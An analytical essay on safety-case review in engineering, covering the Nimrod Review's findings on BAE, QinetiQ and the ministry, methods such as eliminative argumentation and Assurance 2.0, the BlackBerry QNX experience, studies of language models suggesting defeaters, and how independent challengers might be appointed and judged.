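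Haddon-Cave recalled in his speech that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The reviewers accepted the case because they thought it was complete, and because the general belief that the Nimrod was safe gave them little reason to doubt it.

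BAE's conduct makes the reviewers' mistake easier to understand, but it doesn't excuse them. They mainly missed that nobody had finished the work, and a reader needed no knowledge of fuel systems to notice that four in ten hazards were still open. Haddon-Cave blames both organisations for not reading the reports properly, which makes sense only if the reports would have shown the gaps.

The meetings gave the ministry's and QinetiQ's representatives a false sense of security. Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for cases like this, where a safety activity gives people more confidence than is justified by what it reveals about real problems.

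An assessor can approve a document without opening it, as QinetiQ did. That would be harder for a challenger who had to submit a list of specific objections, although a lazy one could still fill the list with trivial points from the first few pages.

Nobody could have relied on QinetiQ as a challenger anyway, because its role was never clear. Haddon-Cave criticises QinetiQ for failing to clarify that role, and the ministry for failing to appoint an auditor properly. Each may have assumed the other was doing the checking. In the executive summary, his criticisms of QinetiQ also concern BAE's reports, and he mentions no outside check there on the project team's own classification of H73. The team had begun as a reviewer but became an author, so the case then needed another reviewer.

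### How much of this was bias?

Haddon-Cave describes incompetence, complacency and cynicism, and each needs a different remedy. The causes in this table are a judgement based on his findings, and some failures had more than one cause.

| Failure | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| People assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" | A prior belief that nobody tested |
| BAE left many hazards open and unclassified | Haste and poor planning |
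| BAE did not disclose how many it had left | Deliberate concealment |
| The project team did not check BAE's work | Weak management, at a time of cuts |
| The project team classified H73 as "Tolerable" | Weak competence, bias, or both |
| QinetiQ signed without reading | Laxness and an unclear role |

The first row looks most like confirmation bias, but Leveson's account of authors who gather support for safety doesn't fit it very well. The Nimrod team collected too little evidence of any kind, and a case with 40% of its hazards open is weak advocacy. The belief that the aircraft was safe seems to have made the work feel pointless. That belief came from the flying record, so it would have existed even if the ministry had asked only for a hazard analysis, without a safety argument. Such an analysis would have required the same hazard assessment that BAE failed to finish.

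The classification of H73 is harder to explain. A biased team would have rated it "Tolerable", but so might an unbiased team that lacked the necessary expertise. If most of the team's other mistakes also made the aircraft look safer, that would suggest bias. Haddon-Cave found BAE's work riddled with errors of fact, analysis and risk categorisation, but in his executive summary he doesn't count how many made the aircraft look safer and how many made it look more dangerous. An accident inquiry is also poorly suited to finding errors that overstate risk, because overrating a hazard doesn't bring down an aircraft.

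BAE's managers knew that they had left hazards open, so their concealment was not bias in the narrow sense. News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict* reports that Haddon-Cave held the company's leadership responsible for its culture and called BAE "a company in denial" throughout his review. An adversarial reviewer who read the reports could have exposed the concealment, but so could any honest person required to count the open entries.

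Financial pressure explains much of the ministry's part in the failure. Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review* describes a drive to cut the defence support organisation's output costs by 20% in five years, which distracted people from airworthiness. A report on the Nimrod had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources conflicted with growing demands. In *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a partisan web page, a campaigner objects that Haddon-Cave dated the decline to 1998 when the policy behind it went back to 1988. The dispute makes little difference here because the cuts preceded the safety case on either account.

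It is less certain how much commercial pressure affected BAE's work. Haddon-Cave says the company rushed the work and cut corners, which could reflect the terms of the contract, other priorities or indifference. He also criticises military safety cases in general, saying that consultants padded them to justify their invoices and that the cases tended to reach the conclusion the customer or designer wanted.

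### Did Haddon-Cave blame safety cases?

In the executive summary of his Nimrod investigation, Haddon-Cave uses the words "primary responsibility" about three managers at BAE, three members of the project team and two employees of QinetiQ. Leveson is wrong to write in her lecture slides that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave also says that the design flaws played a crucial part, and that cuts and reorganisation at the ministry played a major part. An "ineffective and wasteful" safety case regime is one of eight shortcomings he found in the military airworthiness system.

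He also thought a good safety case would have saved the aircraft. He writes that if its authors had shown proper skill, care and attention, they would have identified the fire risks and dealt with them. Hawkins quotes this conclusion in defence of safety cases. It is reasonable to infer that they would have found the risk, because H73 was already in the log. It is less certain that someone would then have dealt with it. A duct rupture on a Nimrod in November 2004 did not prompt enough action, so a well-argued paragraph about the same duct might not have done so either.

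Leveson's claim is better supported if she means that Haddon-Cave shared her criticisms. He lists a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases, including that they argue a platform is safe when they should examine why hazards might make it unsafe, and so become "self-fulfilling prophesies". He told the nuclear conference that they had become positively dangerous because they lulled people into a false sense of security. He also warned there that an argument in GSN can become self-fulfilling, since its top goal is to prove the system safe. He and Leveson disagree about the remedy. In the same speech he called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used, and the first of his six recommendations about them was that the ministry should keep them.

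Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases in a different form, called "Risk Cases". The ministry's existing standard defined a safety case as a compelling, comprehensive and valid case that a system is safe. His definition was more modest: "A Risk Case is reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP." ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reductions in risk would cost far more than they were worth. He thought the new name would remind people to manage risk and stop assuming safety. Each type of aircraft would have one short Risk Case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. The armed services or their regulator would write it themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers.

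Some of this addresses what went wrong. People who repaired fuel leaks at Kinloss could have challenged the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway, and a short document is harder to sign without reading. The new definition also changes the author's goal, although an author can still set out to reach a conclusion of "reasonable confirmation".

The Nimrod example gives less support for bringing the work in-house. In his speech Haddon-Cave described the safety case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer, but according to his own report the ministry's team did the third phase, in which it labelled H73 tolerable. An in-house team may know the aircraft better, but in this case it was the in-house team that made the decisive mistake.

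The six recommendations also don't require anyone to argue that the Risk Case is wrong. Haddon-Cave wanted an independent airworthiness authority and a "Questioning Culture", and he commended Kelly's complaint that safety cases too often lack a skilled challenger. But he wanted the regulator to own each Risk Case, which would give the body best placed to challenge it a reason to defend it.

### What one accident can show

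The Nimrod case shows that an independent review can fail because nobody reads the evidence, even when the ministry has appointed an adviser, held meetings and collected signatures. Anyone who proposes adversarial review therefore has to explain why a challenger would read the evidence when QinetiQ, the adviser on the Nimrod, did not.

A single accident can't show how often this happens. Haddon-Cave investigated the Nimrod's safety case because an aircraft blew up, and nobody holds an inquiry when a reviewer finds a faulty duct and prevents an accident. He also criticised military safety cases in general, but the ministry had required them only since 2002. Risktec, in *The folly of 'paper safety'*, points out that other hazardous industries with a longer history of safety cases had also struggled to use them well.

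Haddon-Cave's speech quotes at length from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. This testimony makes it less likely that the Nimrod's reviewers were uniquely bad, although the inspector was also speaking after a disaster, when weak audits are easiest to notice.

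The accident is even weaker evidence on whether an adversarial review would correct an author's bias, because the Nimrod never had one. Its reviewers hardly looked at the argument, whereas Leveson fears that regulators will look hard at an argument and fail to see past the author's point of view. A determined challenger might have done much better, or might have spent a month on minor hazards and let H73 through.

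Hindsight also affects some of Haddon-Cave's findings more than others. After the fire, H73 stands out from every other entry in the log, and its classification as tolerable looks absurd. In 2004 it was one of many unresolved hazards on an aircraft that had flown for decades, and a competent engineer might have rated it too low. Baber's defence, that the team did not know then what it knew later, has some merit here. But it does not excuse the failure to read the reports, because the reviewers could have seen that BAE had left hazards open without knowing which of them would kill someone.

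## Can authors be made to look for reasons why their system is unsafe?

QinetiQ's failure on the Nimrod is a reason not to rely only on reviewers to question a safety case. If the people who write a safety case had to list the ways it could be wrong, it would get some scrutiny even if nobody outside read it. Several methods try to achieve this by changing the author's task. They are cheap because they need no opponent, but the author looking for flaws would still prefer not to find any.

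### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known method, now called eliminative argumentation. Their *Eliminative Induction* builds on Francis Bacon's idea that people gain confidence in a claim by ruling out reasons to doubt it. On this view, a successful test adds no confidence until someone says which doubt it removes.

The author states a claim, then lists its defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. These can be counterexamples to the claim, faults in the evidence or conditions under which the reasoning would fail. For each defeater, she tries to find evidence or an argument that removes it. The new evidence raises new doubts, so she repeats the process until no further doubt seems credible. She records any defeaters she can't remove as "residual doubt".

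Their example is a medical device with a keypad, and the claim is that the key markings are unambiguous. As evidence, the team has an expert review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. Many safety cases would end with this evidence, but here the author has to ask what could be wrong with it, and she arrives at six doubts.

| Doubt | Removed? |
|---|---|
| The experts reviewed an out-of-date design | Yes |
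| The review process was deficient | Yes |
| The logs were inaccurate | Yes |
| There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Yes |
| The users were not typical | No |
| The conditions of use were not typical | No |

Goodenough and his colleagues write the author's confidence in this claim as 4|6, which they read as "four out of six". In general, an author who has removed i of n doubts has confidence i|n. A score of 0|n means no confidence, and n|n means total confidence. They stress that i|n is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true.

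The two remaining doubts are the ones that matter for the alarm on the home infusion pump. The safety case's author tested the alarm with healthy volunteers in a quiet room, and to fill in a similar table she would have had to write down that neither the people nor the room was typical. Goodenough and colleagues also recommend listing the defeaters before deciding how to answer them. An author who does this chooses her tests to settle doubts, so she is less likely to start with an easy test and build the argument around it.

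### What the score can hide

The i|n notation comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who meant something stricter by it. Graydon (2016) explains in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* that Cohen wanted each field of study to have its own ordered list of tests, starting with the factor most likely to prove a hypothesis wrong. Each test would include all the earlier ones, so Cohen's score was a rank. A hypothesis that passed the fourth test had survived everything that one stuck at the third had, plus one more factor. Cohen's example was Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put sugar on blue card and watched the bees come back to it, but he also had to vary things like smell and shape, in case the bees were recognising those instead.

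Goodenough and colleagues dropped the fixed order and now just count doubts. Readers can no longer tell from the number which doubts the author removed, so the number is easy to inflate.

Suppose the pump's safety case author lists two doubts about her alarm test, that the stopwatch ran slow and that real homes are noisy. She checks the stopwatch, which removes the first doubt, and scores 1|2. She then thinks of eight more doubts that are just as easy to remove, removes them all, and scores 9|10, though the alarm is no more audible than before. If she had forgotten about noisy homes, or never thought of them, she would score 9|9, which counts as total confidence.

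The method's inventors knew about part of this problem. Graydon quotes an earlier report of theirs in which the same claim and evidence can come out as 1|2 or 3|4, depending on how the analyst divides up the doubts. They advise ignoring the ratio and looking at how many doubts remain. That solves the problem of padding, since 1|2 and 9|10 both leave one doubt. It doesn't help with omission, because a doubt that nobody wrote down isn't counted. It even gives the author a small incentive to stop looking for doubts, since every hard one she adds and can't remove makes her case look worse than a less thorough colleague's.

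They also answer the complaint that doubts differ in importance. They argue that developers wouldn't count trivial doubts, just as developers don't fill safety cases with wildly unlikely hazards to look thorough. This is optimistic, given the consultants who padded military safety cases to justify their invoices. Even an honest author's bias would affect her judgement of which doubts are trivial. Graydon recommends giving the count a different name from Cohen's and telling regulators and developers that its validity still needs careful study.

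The method does allow for doubts that nobody has listed. In the keypad example, one defeater is that the team may not have identified every relevant design error. No test can remove that kind of doubt. The author can only argue that the team searched well, and she is a poor judge of her own search. The list of doubts is therefore much more useful than the score, and a reader should treat 9|9 as describing only the doubts on the list.

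### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, want to make searching for defeaters compulsory in every safety case. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they agree that competent and diligent outside reviewers are a good defence against confirmation bias, but worry that such reviewers typically appear only periodically, and mostly towards the end of a case's development. By then the team has chosen its tests and probably built most of the system, so Bloomfield and Rushby want safeguards at every step of the writing.

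They compare defeaters to hazards, and think safety case authors should search for defeaters just as systematically and keep a similar log of them. Their standard for accepting a case is "indefeasibility", which means the team has dealt with every doubt it identified and no credible remaining doubt would change the conclusion. Minor doubts can stay if someone has examined and deliberately accepted them.

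They also want authors to ask whether a piece of evidence could tell a true claim from a false one. If c is the claim and e the evidence, one measure of the evidence's strength, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is its probability if the claim is false. The result is near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

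An example with invented numbers is the claim that carers will hear the pump's alarm in an ordinary home. If the claim is true, volunteers in a quiet room will almost certainly hear the alarm (probability 0.99). If the claim is false because televisions drown the alarm out, the volunteers will probably still hear it in a quiet room (probability 0.95). The measure comes to about 0.02, so the test is nearly worthless. A pass in a noisy kitchen might have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend using actual numbers in most cases, and think "low", "medium" and "high" will do. The calculation is a good guard against easy tests because an author who works through it has to imagine that her claim is false.

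Their other main demand is that each step of reasoning be deductive where possible, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. The pump case fails this test badly because of the kinked tube. To close the gap, the author has to add a claim that the case covers every way an overdose could happen, and support it with evidence such as a hazard analysis. Somebody might think of the tube while doing this. The rule shows the author where to look, but she still needs the knowledge or imagination to find the problem.

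*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes software that tracks all this. A user can attach a doubt to any part of the diagram, even one as vague as a feeling that something is missing. Until someone investigates it, the software treats that part and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, so the case can't count as complete. If the investigation confirms the doubt, the team has to change the argument, and perhaps the system too, or accept the flaw as a small residual risk. The software treats a claim with nothing beneath it the same way, so the hazards that BAE left open on the Nimrod would have made the whole case show up as unfinished. People might have noticed that even in a PowerPoint presentation.

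However, the software treats each step of the argument as sound unless someone attaches a doubt, so an author who raises no doubts gets a clean diagram. Bloomfield and colleagues urge developers to generate doubts deliberately, but leave the hard part, how to search for them, to a separate document. Their software makes a recorded doubt difficult to ignore, but the failure that Leveson describes happens earlier, when the doubt never occurs to anyone.

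### Challenging each layer as it is written

Hawkins thinks the existing diagrams are adequate and disagrees with people who see new notations and software as the answer. In his view, authors use the diagrams in the wrong order. They complete the argument and then wait for a reviewer to attack it, so they have no reason to consider how it might fail. This order also means that the safety case describes the design after it is finished, when it could have been used to change it.

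His process has six stages. In the first, the author writes one level of the argument, such as the pump's main claim and the three subclaims beneath it. In the second, she plays the challenger and looks for significant objections to that level. In the third, she decides how to answer each objection, and in the fourth she carries out those answers before writing the next level down. She repeats these four stages until evidence supports every claim. The fifth stage is an independent review, which can take place at the end of any cycle. In the sixth, the operator watches for changes and new evidence for as long as the system is in use.

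Hawkins allows five kinds of answer to an objection. The author can rebut it, or change the system or the argument. She can give reasons to trust whatever the objection casts doubt on, such as the process that produced a document. She can rely on something that has to happen while the system is in service, such as training or maintenance. Or she can set up monitoring to detect the problem if it appears.

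The timing is the most valuable part of the process. An author who attacks the top level of the pump case before anyone runs a test might think of the kinked tube while adding a flow sensor still only means changing a drawing. In Kelly's Sellafield example, the designers had to start again twice because the safety department saw their proposal too late.

Hawkins is less convincing on how hard authors will attack their own work. He sensibly tells them to concentrate on significant objections, and he accepts that they will sometimes find none. He writes that checking and finding nothing is itself an important activity that builds confidence, but an author who didn't check properly becomes more confident for no reason. He also wants to keep a record of old objections to show readers that the team worked against its own bias, but a reader can't easily tell from the record whether the author left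 out the worst one.

Hawkins's insulin pump example illustrates the difficulty. A general suspicion that the hazard log was incomplete produced mostly paperwork. The missing hazard, allergic reactions, was added only because of a specific fact about earlier pumps. Hawkins has not yet tested the process on a realistic project, but he plans to try it on more complex examples and have independent developers assess it.

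### BlackBerry QNX changes the question

BlackBerry QNX has tried this kind of remedy on a commercial product, its operating system. The company prepared six safety cases for the system between 2010 and 2016. Auditors accepted all six and issued certificates under the general standard for safety-related electronics and, from 2013, also under the standard for road vehicles. In 2018 the company wrote a new case for the same product using eliminative argumentation and found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed.

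The company fixed the trivial problems at once. Others would take longer to fix, so it sent thirteen "concession requests" to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it has found a departure from a particular paragraph of the standard and can't correct it immediately. It sets out a plan for correcting the problem and promises regular progress reports.

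Chris Hobbs, who wrote the company's account, gives most of the credit to a change in the questions. One of his examples is static analysis, in which a tool checks code for errors without running it. Programmers at QNX had to publish static analysis results whenever they submitted a code change for review. They also had to declare and justify any new warning, and get an extra approval before the code went in.

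For the earlier cases, the safety team had asked whether people followed this process. The programmers said they did, and an audit of randomly chosen review requests supported this. In 2018 the team asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when people had not followed it. Some programmers said they always published the results when they first submitted code, but didn't always publish new results when reviewers asked for changes and they resubmitted it a second or third time. This had bothered some of them for a while, but it had never seemed serious enough to report, and nobody had asked them about it.

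A safety engineer with Goodenough's 2015 list of four standard reasons to distrust a clean static analysis could have raised this doubt years earlier. One of the reasons was "Not all code has been analyzed." The others were that the tools miss some kinds of error, that people used them incorrectly, and that a human checking the warnings overlooked a real mistake.

Hobbs gives two more examples. QNX periodically sends its customers a document about bugs that could affect safety. When the team deliberately doubted that it went out on time, they found that it sometimes did not, although people would have said it went out regularly if asked. Managers then added a measure of punctuality to their quarterly review. The team also questioned tests in which engineers deliberately inject faults into the core of the operating system. They could not rule out that these faults differed from the random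 errors that occur in real use, so the company began making the tests more realistic.

This is better evidence than an invented example, but it is a company's report on its own product. Hobbs was not a neutral observer either, having already argued that the usual notation encourages confirmation bias. No second team wrote the 2018 case in the old way for comparison. A team trying a new method may work harder, and anyone who looks at an old argument again may notice something new. The result would be easier to interpret if Hobbs had given the number of previously missed problems found while writing each of the earlier cases. If writing the 2014 case had turned up fifteen, the twenty in 2018 would be unremarkable.

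A fresh look probably doesn't explain everything, because the company had already taken five after 2010. It had also written a second version of every case in a format that leaves room for doubt, and that evidently wasn't enough. The programmers who knew about the missing analyses mentioned them only when someone asked for an exception, which is hard to attribute to extra effort or a tidier diagram. Hobbs admits that an audit could have found every one of his examples without the new method, but points out that the audits didn't.

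It is less clear how far the result extends. Somebody already knew about the static analysis problem, so the company needed only a question that would prompt them to mention it. The same question might have worked on the Nimrod, where maintainers at Kinloss had years of experience with fuel leaks and hardly knew that the safety case existed. It wouldn't help with a kinked tube that nobody had thought about. Hobbs says that turning questions round also revealed problems in the software's design and implementation, but he doesn't describe any. His three examples are a gap in a procedure, a late document and an unrealistic test. All are worth fixing, but they don't show how much safer the operating system became.

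The method's success also depends on the company's motives. QNX volunteered thirteen shortcomings to the organisation that certifies its product, but Hobbs remarks that this kind of honesty may not suit someone trying to push an inadequate product through certification. A company in that position could ask the same questions privately and leave the worst answers out.

### Doubts from a language model

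A machine might suggest doubts that authors fail to think of. Researchers have been testing this since about 2024, mostly by giving a language model part of an assurance case and asking it for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument.

*CoDefeater* (2024) is one paper on using language models to generate defeaters. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works for NASA, six of which used models this way. In one study they describe, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors compared its answers with defeaters that people had written and judged that the model had completely identified more than half of them.

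A match rate like this is weak evidence. Graydon and Lehman point out that the examples in such studies came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might be reproducing answers from its training data. The examples were also small academic ones that leave out much of what real certification involves. And matching a list that people wrote can't show that a model can find what people miss.

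A study by Torin Viger of the University of Toronto and his collaborators addresses the question more directly. They generated 171 defeaters and had reviewers assess them. In a separate user study, eight practitioners used the system while developing assurance cases. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports that the practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases and found the suggestions especially useful as a check after their own first pass. About 52% of the generated defeaters were specific about what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. About 30% of the defeaters in the user study came only from the model, and about 23% came only from people.

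That 30% is the best sign so far that a model can find doubts that authors don't think of. But the figure doesn't show whether a person left out a doubt because she didn't think of it, ran out of time, or thought it too trivial to write down. Eight practitioners is also a small group, and Viger's collaborators include people from the company that has since built the feature into its commercial software.

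Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless when it suggests doubts. If a model invents evidence that a car's brakes work at night, someone could die, but if it invents a doubt, an engineer wastes some time. This argument holds for any single suggestion, but less clearly for a long list, since an author who has dismissed fifty machine-made doubts would have a score of 50|50 and may feel that she has been very thorough. Graydon and Lehman add that judging a model's suggestions is a different task from thinking up doubts, and nobody knows how well people do it.

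There is some evidence that people do it inconsistently. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, went back to the 171 defeaters, which concerned a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it stated the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. Rohlinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

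κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The values ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. On the reasons given for the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers agreed in 42 cases out of 75, or 56%, when chance alone would have produced about 57%. The measure is a little harsh, because both reviewers gave mostly top marks, and that makes chance agreement high. Still, they disagreed about 33 of the 75.

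Rohlinger and colleagues propose replacing this subjective scoring with a classifier trained on defeaters that the reviewers agreed about. Its average F1 score is 0.84, where 1 is perfect. This would make the scores more consistent, but the classifier only learns to recognise doubts that reviewers would consider specific and reasonable. Someone still has to look at the system to find out whether a doubt is correct.

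It is also unclear how much any of this adds to ordinary hazard analysis. Graydon and Lehman note that some published defeaters are just failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which a safety engineer should already have considered. They suggest comparing the models with a cheaper alternative, a checklist of common defeaters that people could work through. Goodenough's four doubts about static analysis would be a good start to such a checklist. Graydon and Lehman concluded in May 2025 that the existing studies had not shown that the models work.

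Viger's practitioners also rejected roughly two thirds of the model's suggestions. Many of those rejections may have been justified, but the people making them were also building the safety cases. If one suggestion is that a television might drown out the pump's alarm, the person writing the pump's safety case can decide that it is trivial and delete it, and no one else will know it came up.

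## How does a separate challenger attack a safety argument?

An author who thinks up doubts about her own safety case, or gets them from a language model, can delete the ones she dislikes. A separate challenger prevents this, because his objections aren't hers to remove and stay on the record until she answers them. The procedure has roughly six steps. Someone appoints the challenger and gives him the evidence, and he records his objections to particular claims. The author answers, a third person rules on each answer, and the project decides what to change.

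Much of the published advice comes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), the British professional network that maintains the GSN notation. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) has one chapter on avoiding bias and another on "dialectic argument", an exchange of challenges and responses. The group admits that the practice is fairly immature, with few public examples of its use on real projects. Most of the choices below are therefore based on reasoning rather than on results from real projects.

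### Appointing the challenger

A colleague from another department costs little and already knows the product, but he has the same employer as the author and probably many of the same assumptions. An outsider has fewer loyalties but needs to learn more about the product. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and five co-authors, recommends that AI developers use both. Its "dialectical method" starts with a safety case team from varied backgrounds, who attack their own argument in regular sessions. They use aids such as a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that the safety case has failed and look for the most likely reason. Next, experts from elsewhere in the company, who had no direct part in the work, look for further defeaters. Finally, outsiders such as testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers do the same. The team revises the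 case after each round.

This order lets cheap reviewers remove the easy flaws before the expensive ones arrive. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) describes such reviews as manual work that needs costly expertise. The drawback is that the outsiders see the argument after two earlier rounds have polished it, and possibly after the company has committed to the design.

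If the developer chooses and pays the challenger, the challenger has a reason to be gentle, because he may want the next contract. A regulator could instead choose the challenger and bill the developer. Payment could also depend on results. Barrett's team mentions bug bounties, which reward people for each fault they report, as one setting for the external round. A bounty gives the challenger a strong motive to look for faults, but it also rewards trivial objections unless somebody judges how serious each one is and the payment depends on that judgment.

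### Evidence and timing

A challenger who sees only the diagram can find gaps in the reasoning but can't judge the evidence. For that he needs the test reports, the raw results, the hazard log and access to the people who did the work. On the Nimrod, the reviewers relied on meetings at which BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group tells authors to go through all the evidence in detail and not to rely on its originator's conclusions, which is good advice for a challenger too.

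Commercial secrecy can limit what a challenger is able to examine. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a set of slides, introduces symbols for challenges. It also sets out how one company can show another only the outer interface of its part of an argument, for instance to protect intellectual property. A pump maker that buys in its alarm might receive the claim "the alarm reaches the stated loudness" without the supporting argument or test results, which would leave a challenger little to work with.

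The challenger can start while the author is still writing or wait until she has finished. The SCSC guidance favours starting early, because a flaw that the author misses may otherwise surface in a late review or an accident. Early changes are also much cheaper. But a challenger who attends every drafting meeting may gradually become a co-author, and attacking the argument at the end would then mean attacking his own advice. A project that can afford two challengers could use one during drafting and keep the other away until the end.

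### Looking for bad reasoning

A challenger can check the argument against a list of common mistakes. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues published such a list in 2006 in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They started from five general catalogues of fallacies, removed the kinds they thought unlikely in a safety case, and ended up with 33 fallacies in eight groups. Two of the fallacies fit the infusion pump argument. Testing the alarm in a quiet room is an "unrepresentative sample". "Fallacious composition" means inferring that a whole system is safe because each part is, without considering how the parts interact, and the pump argument makes this mistake when it leaves out the kinked tube.

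The researchers assumed that safety cases contain no deliberate deception, which seems too charitable given the Nimrod case. They also left out wishful thinking, because nobody would write "this is safe because we want it to be". That omission is reasonable in a list of fallacies to find in the text, but confirmation bias mostly affects what an author leaves out. Only some of the listed fallacies, mainly those under "omission of key evidence", involve looking for what is missing.

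Before compiling the list, two of the researchers separately read three real safety cases, which covered flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing all European airspace. The two aviation cases were preliminary, and the researchers read only their main diagrams, nine pages for one and two for the other. Afterwards they agreed on which of their comments identified genuine fallacies. The overlaps below are calculated from their tallies.

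| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The reviewers therefore had only eight of 45 fallacies in common. This is partly because the aircraft separation case repeated one bad inference many times, and Reviewer A flagged only the first few instances while Reviewer B flagged them all. But that inference accounts for nearly all of one category, and outside that category the reviewers found 13 fallacies in the case, none of which appeared on both lists.

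The airspace figures give a rough estimate of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. Reviewer B found four of Reviewer A's ten fallacies, or 40%. If he also found 40% of all the fallacies in the case, his eight imply a total of 20, six more than the two reviewers found together. Six is only a rough figure, because the numbers are small and the estimate assumes that every fallacy is equally easy to spot. It is still a good reason to appoint two challengers and keep them apart until each has written a list.

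Some of the flaws they found were substantial. The aircraft separation case included a claim of sufficient direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Three of the four reasons given for this were only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The airspace case included an argument that each region was safe but didn't cover handovers of aircraft between controllers in neighboring regions. Both reviewers noticed this omission. However, they were judging the form of the arguments, so their results don't show that any of these systems was dangerous. Greenwell and colleagues also had not yet tested whether people with the list find more flaws than people without it.

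### Recording a challenge

A vague objection such as "the testing seems thin" is easy to dismiss, so the challenger should attach each objection to a specific part of the argument. In version 3 of GSN, a claim or a piece of evidence can challenge any element of the diagram, or any arrow between two elements. The arrows matter because many good objections, such as the one about the quiet room, are to the inference that connects two elements.

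The slides show an unresolved challenge, a successful one and a challenge to a challenge. They refer to Haddon-Cave's criticisms of bias in safety cases when they introduce the new symbols.

The guidance illustrates the symbols with an example in which a team claims to have identified every threat to a system. The team held a structured brainstorm and recorded the results in a register. A challenger objects that brainstorming is a poor method and names a threat that isn't in the register. The author replies that standards recommend brainstorming, and that the threat is unrealistic in the system's operating environment. Both challenges fail, and the team makes no changes.

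This shows how the notation works, but it doesn't make the review look effective. The first reply comes close to the fallacy Greenwell and colleagues call "appeal to common practice", because a standard's recommendation of brainstorming doesn't show that this particular brainstorm was any good. The second reply may be correct, but it doesn't explain why the team hadn't considered and dismissed the threat before the challenger mentioned it, and a register that lacks one threat may lack others.

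### Who rules on the answers?

Barrett and his co-authors justify their method by comparing it to a court, where a defence lawyer and a prosecutor each argue one side. Their steps do not include a judge, though. After each round, the team that wrote the safety case revises it and records whatever it can't readily fix as "residual doubt", so in effect that team decides whether the challenger's objections are valid.

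An independent assessor could rule instead and would usually have the technical knowledge, but the project often appoints her. A regulator has more authority but may have very few staff, as Leveson's figures for offshore inspectors suggest. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wants the arguments for and against safety to go to the duty holder, the person or organisation legally accountable for the system. Duty holders have a strong interest in avoiding an accident but also bear the cost of a delay.

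Another choice is whether a challenge can block acceptance. In the software described by Bloomfield and colleagues, one open doubt prevents a case from counting as complete. This rule makes challenges hard to ignore, but it also gives the company a reason to choose a mild challenger and lets a stubborn one hold up a safe product. A sensible compromise is to let every challenge block acceptance until someone rules on it, and after that to let only upheld challenges block it. Some regulators already have a veto over the whole document. In Britain, a company can't convey gas until the Health and Safety Executive has formally accepted its safety case.

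The process also needs a stopping rule, because each revision gives the challenger something new to attack. The guidance suggests applying a fixed set of guidewords to every part of the argument and stopping once every guideword has been applied. This makes it possible to budget for the work, but the group acknowledges that the method depends on the set being complete.

According to the SCSC guidance, it is especially important to record rejected comments and the reasons for rejecting them, because they leave no trace in the finished argument. Bloomfield and colleagues let authors mark a resolved defeater as "addressed" and keep it as a comment. They advise adding a description of the original problem, since later readers may struggle to understand an objection to an argument that has since changed.

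### A session on the infusion pump

In this invented example, the pump's maker appoints an engineer from another division as challenger and an outside assessor as judge.

The challenger begins with the software's dose limit. The test log shows that the flow never exceeded the maximum, but he asks whether the flow meter was accurate. The author produces calibration certificates from the week before and the week after the test. The assessor checks that the serial numbers match and closes the challenge.

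He then turns to the subclaim "free flow is prevented". In the bench test, a safety clamp closed whenever a technician pulled the tube out of the pump. But a carer could open the clamp by hand, perhaps to clear an air bubble, and forget to close it. The author changes the subclaim to "the clamp prevents free flow when the tube comes out of the pump". The assessor accepts this because the claim now matches the test.

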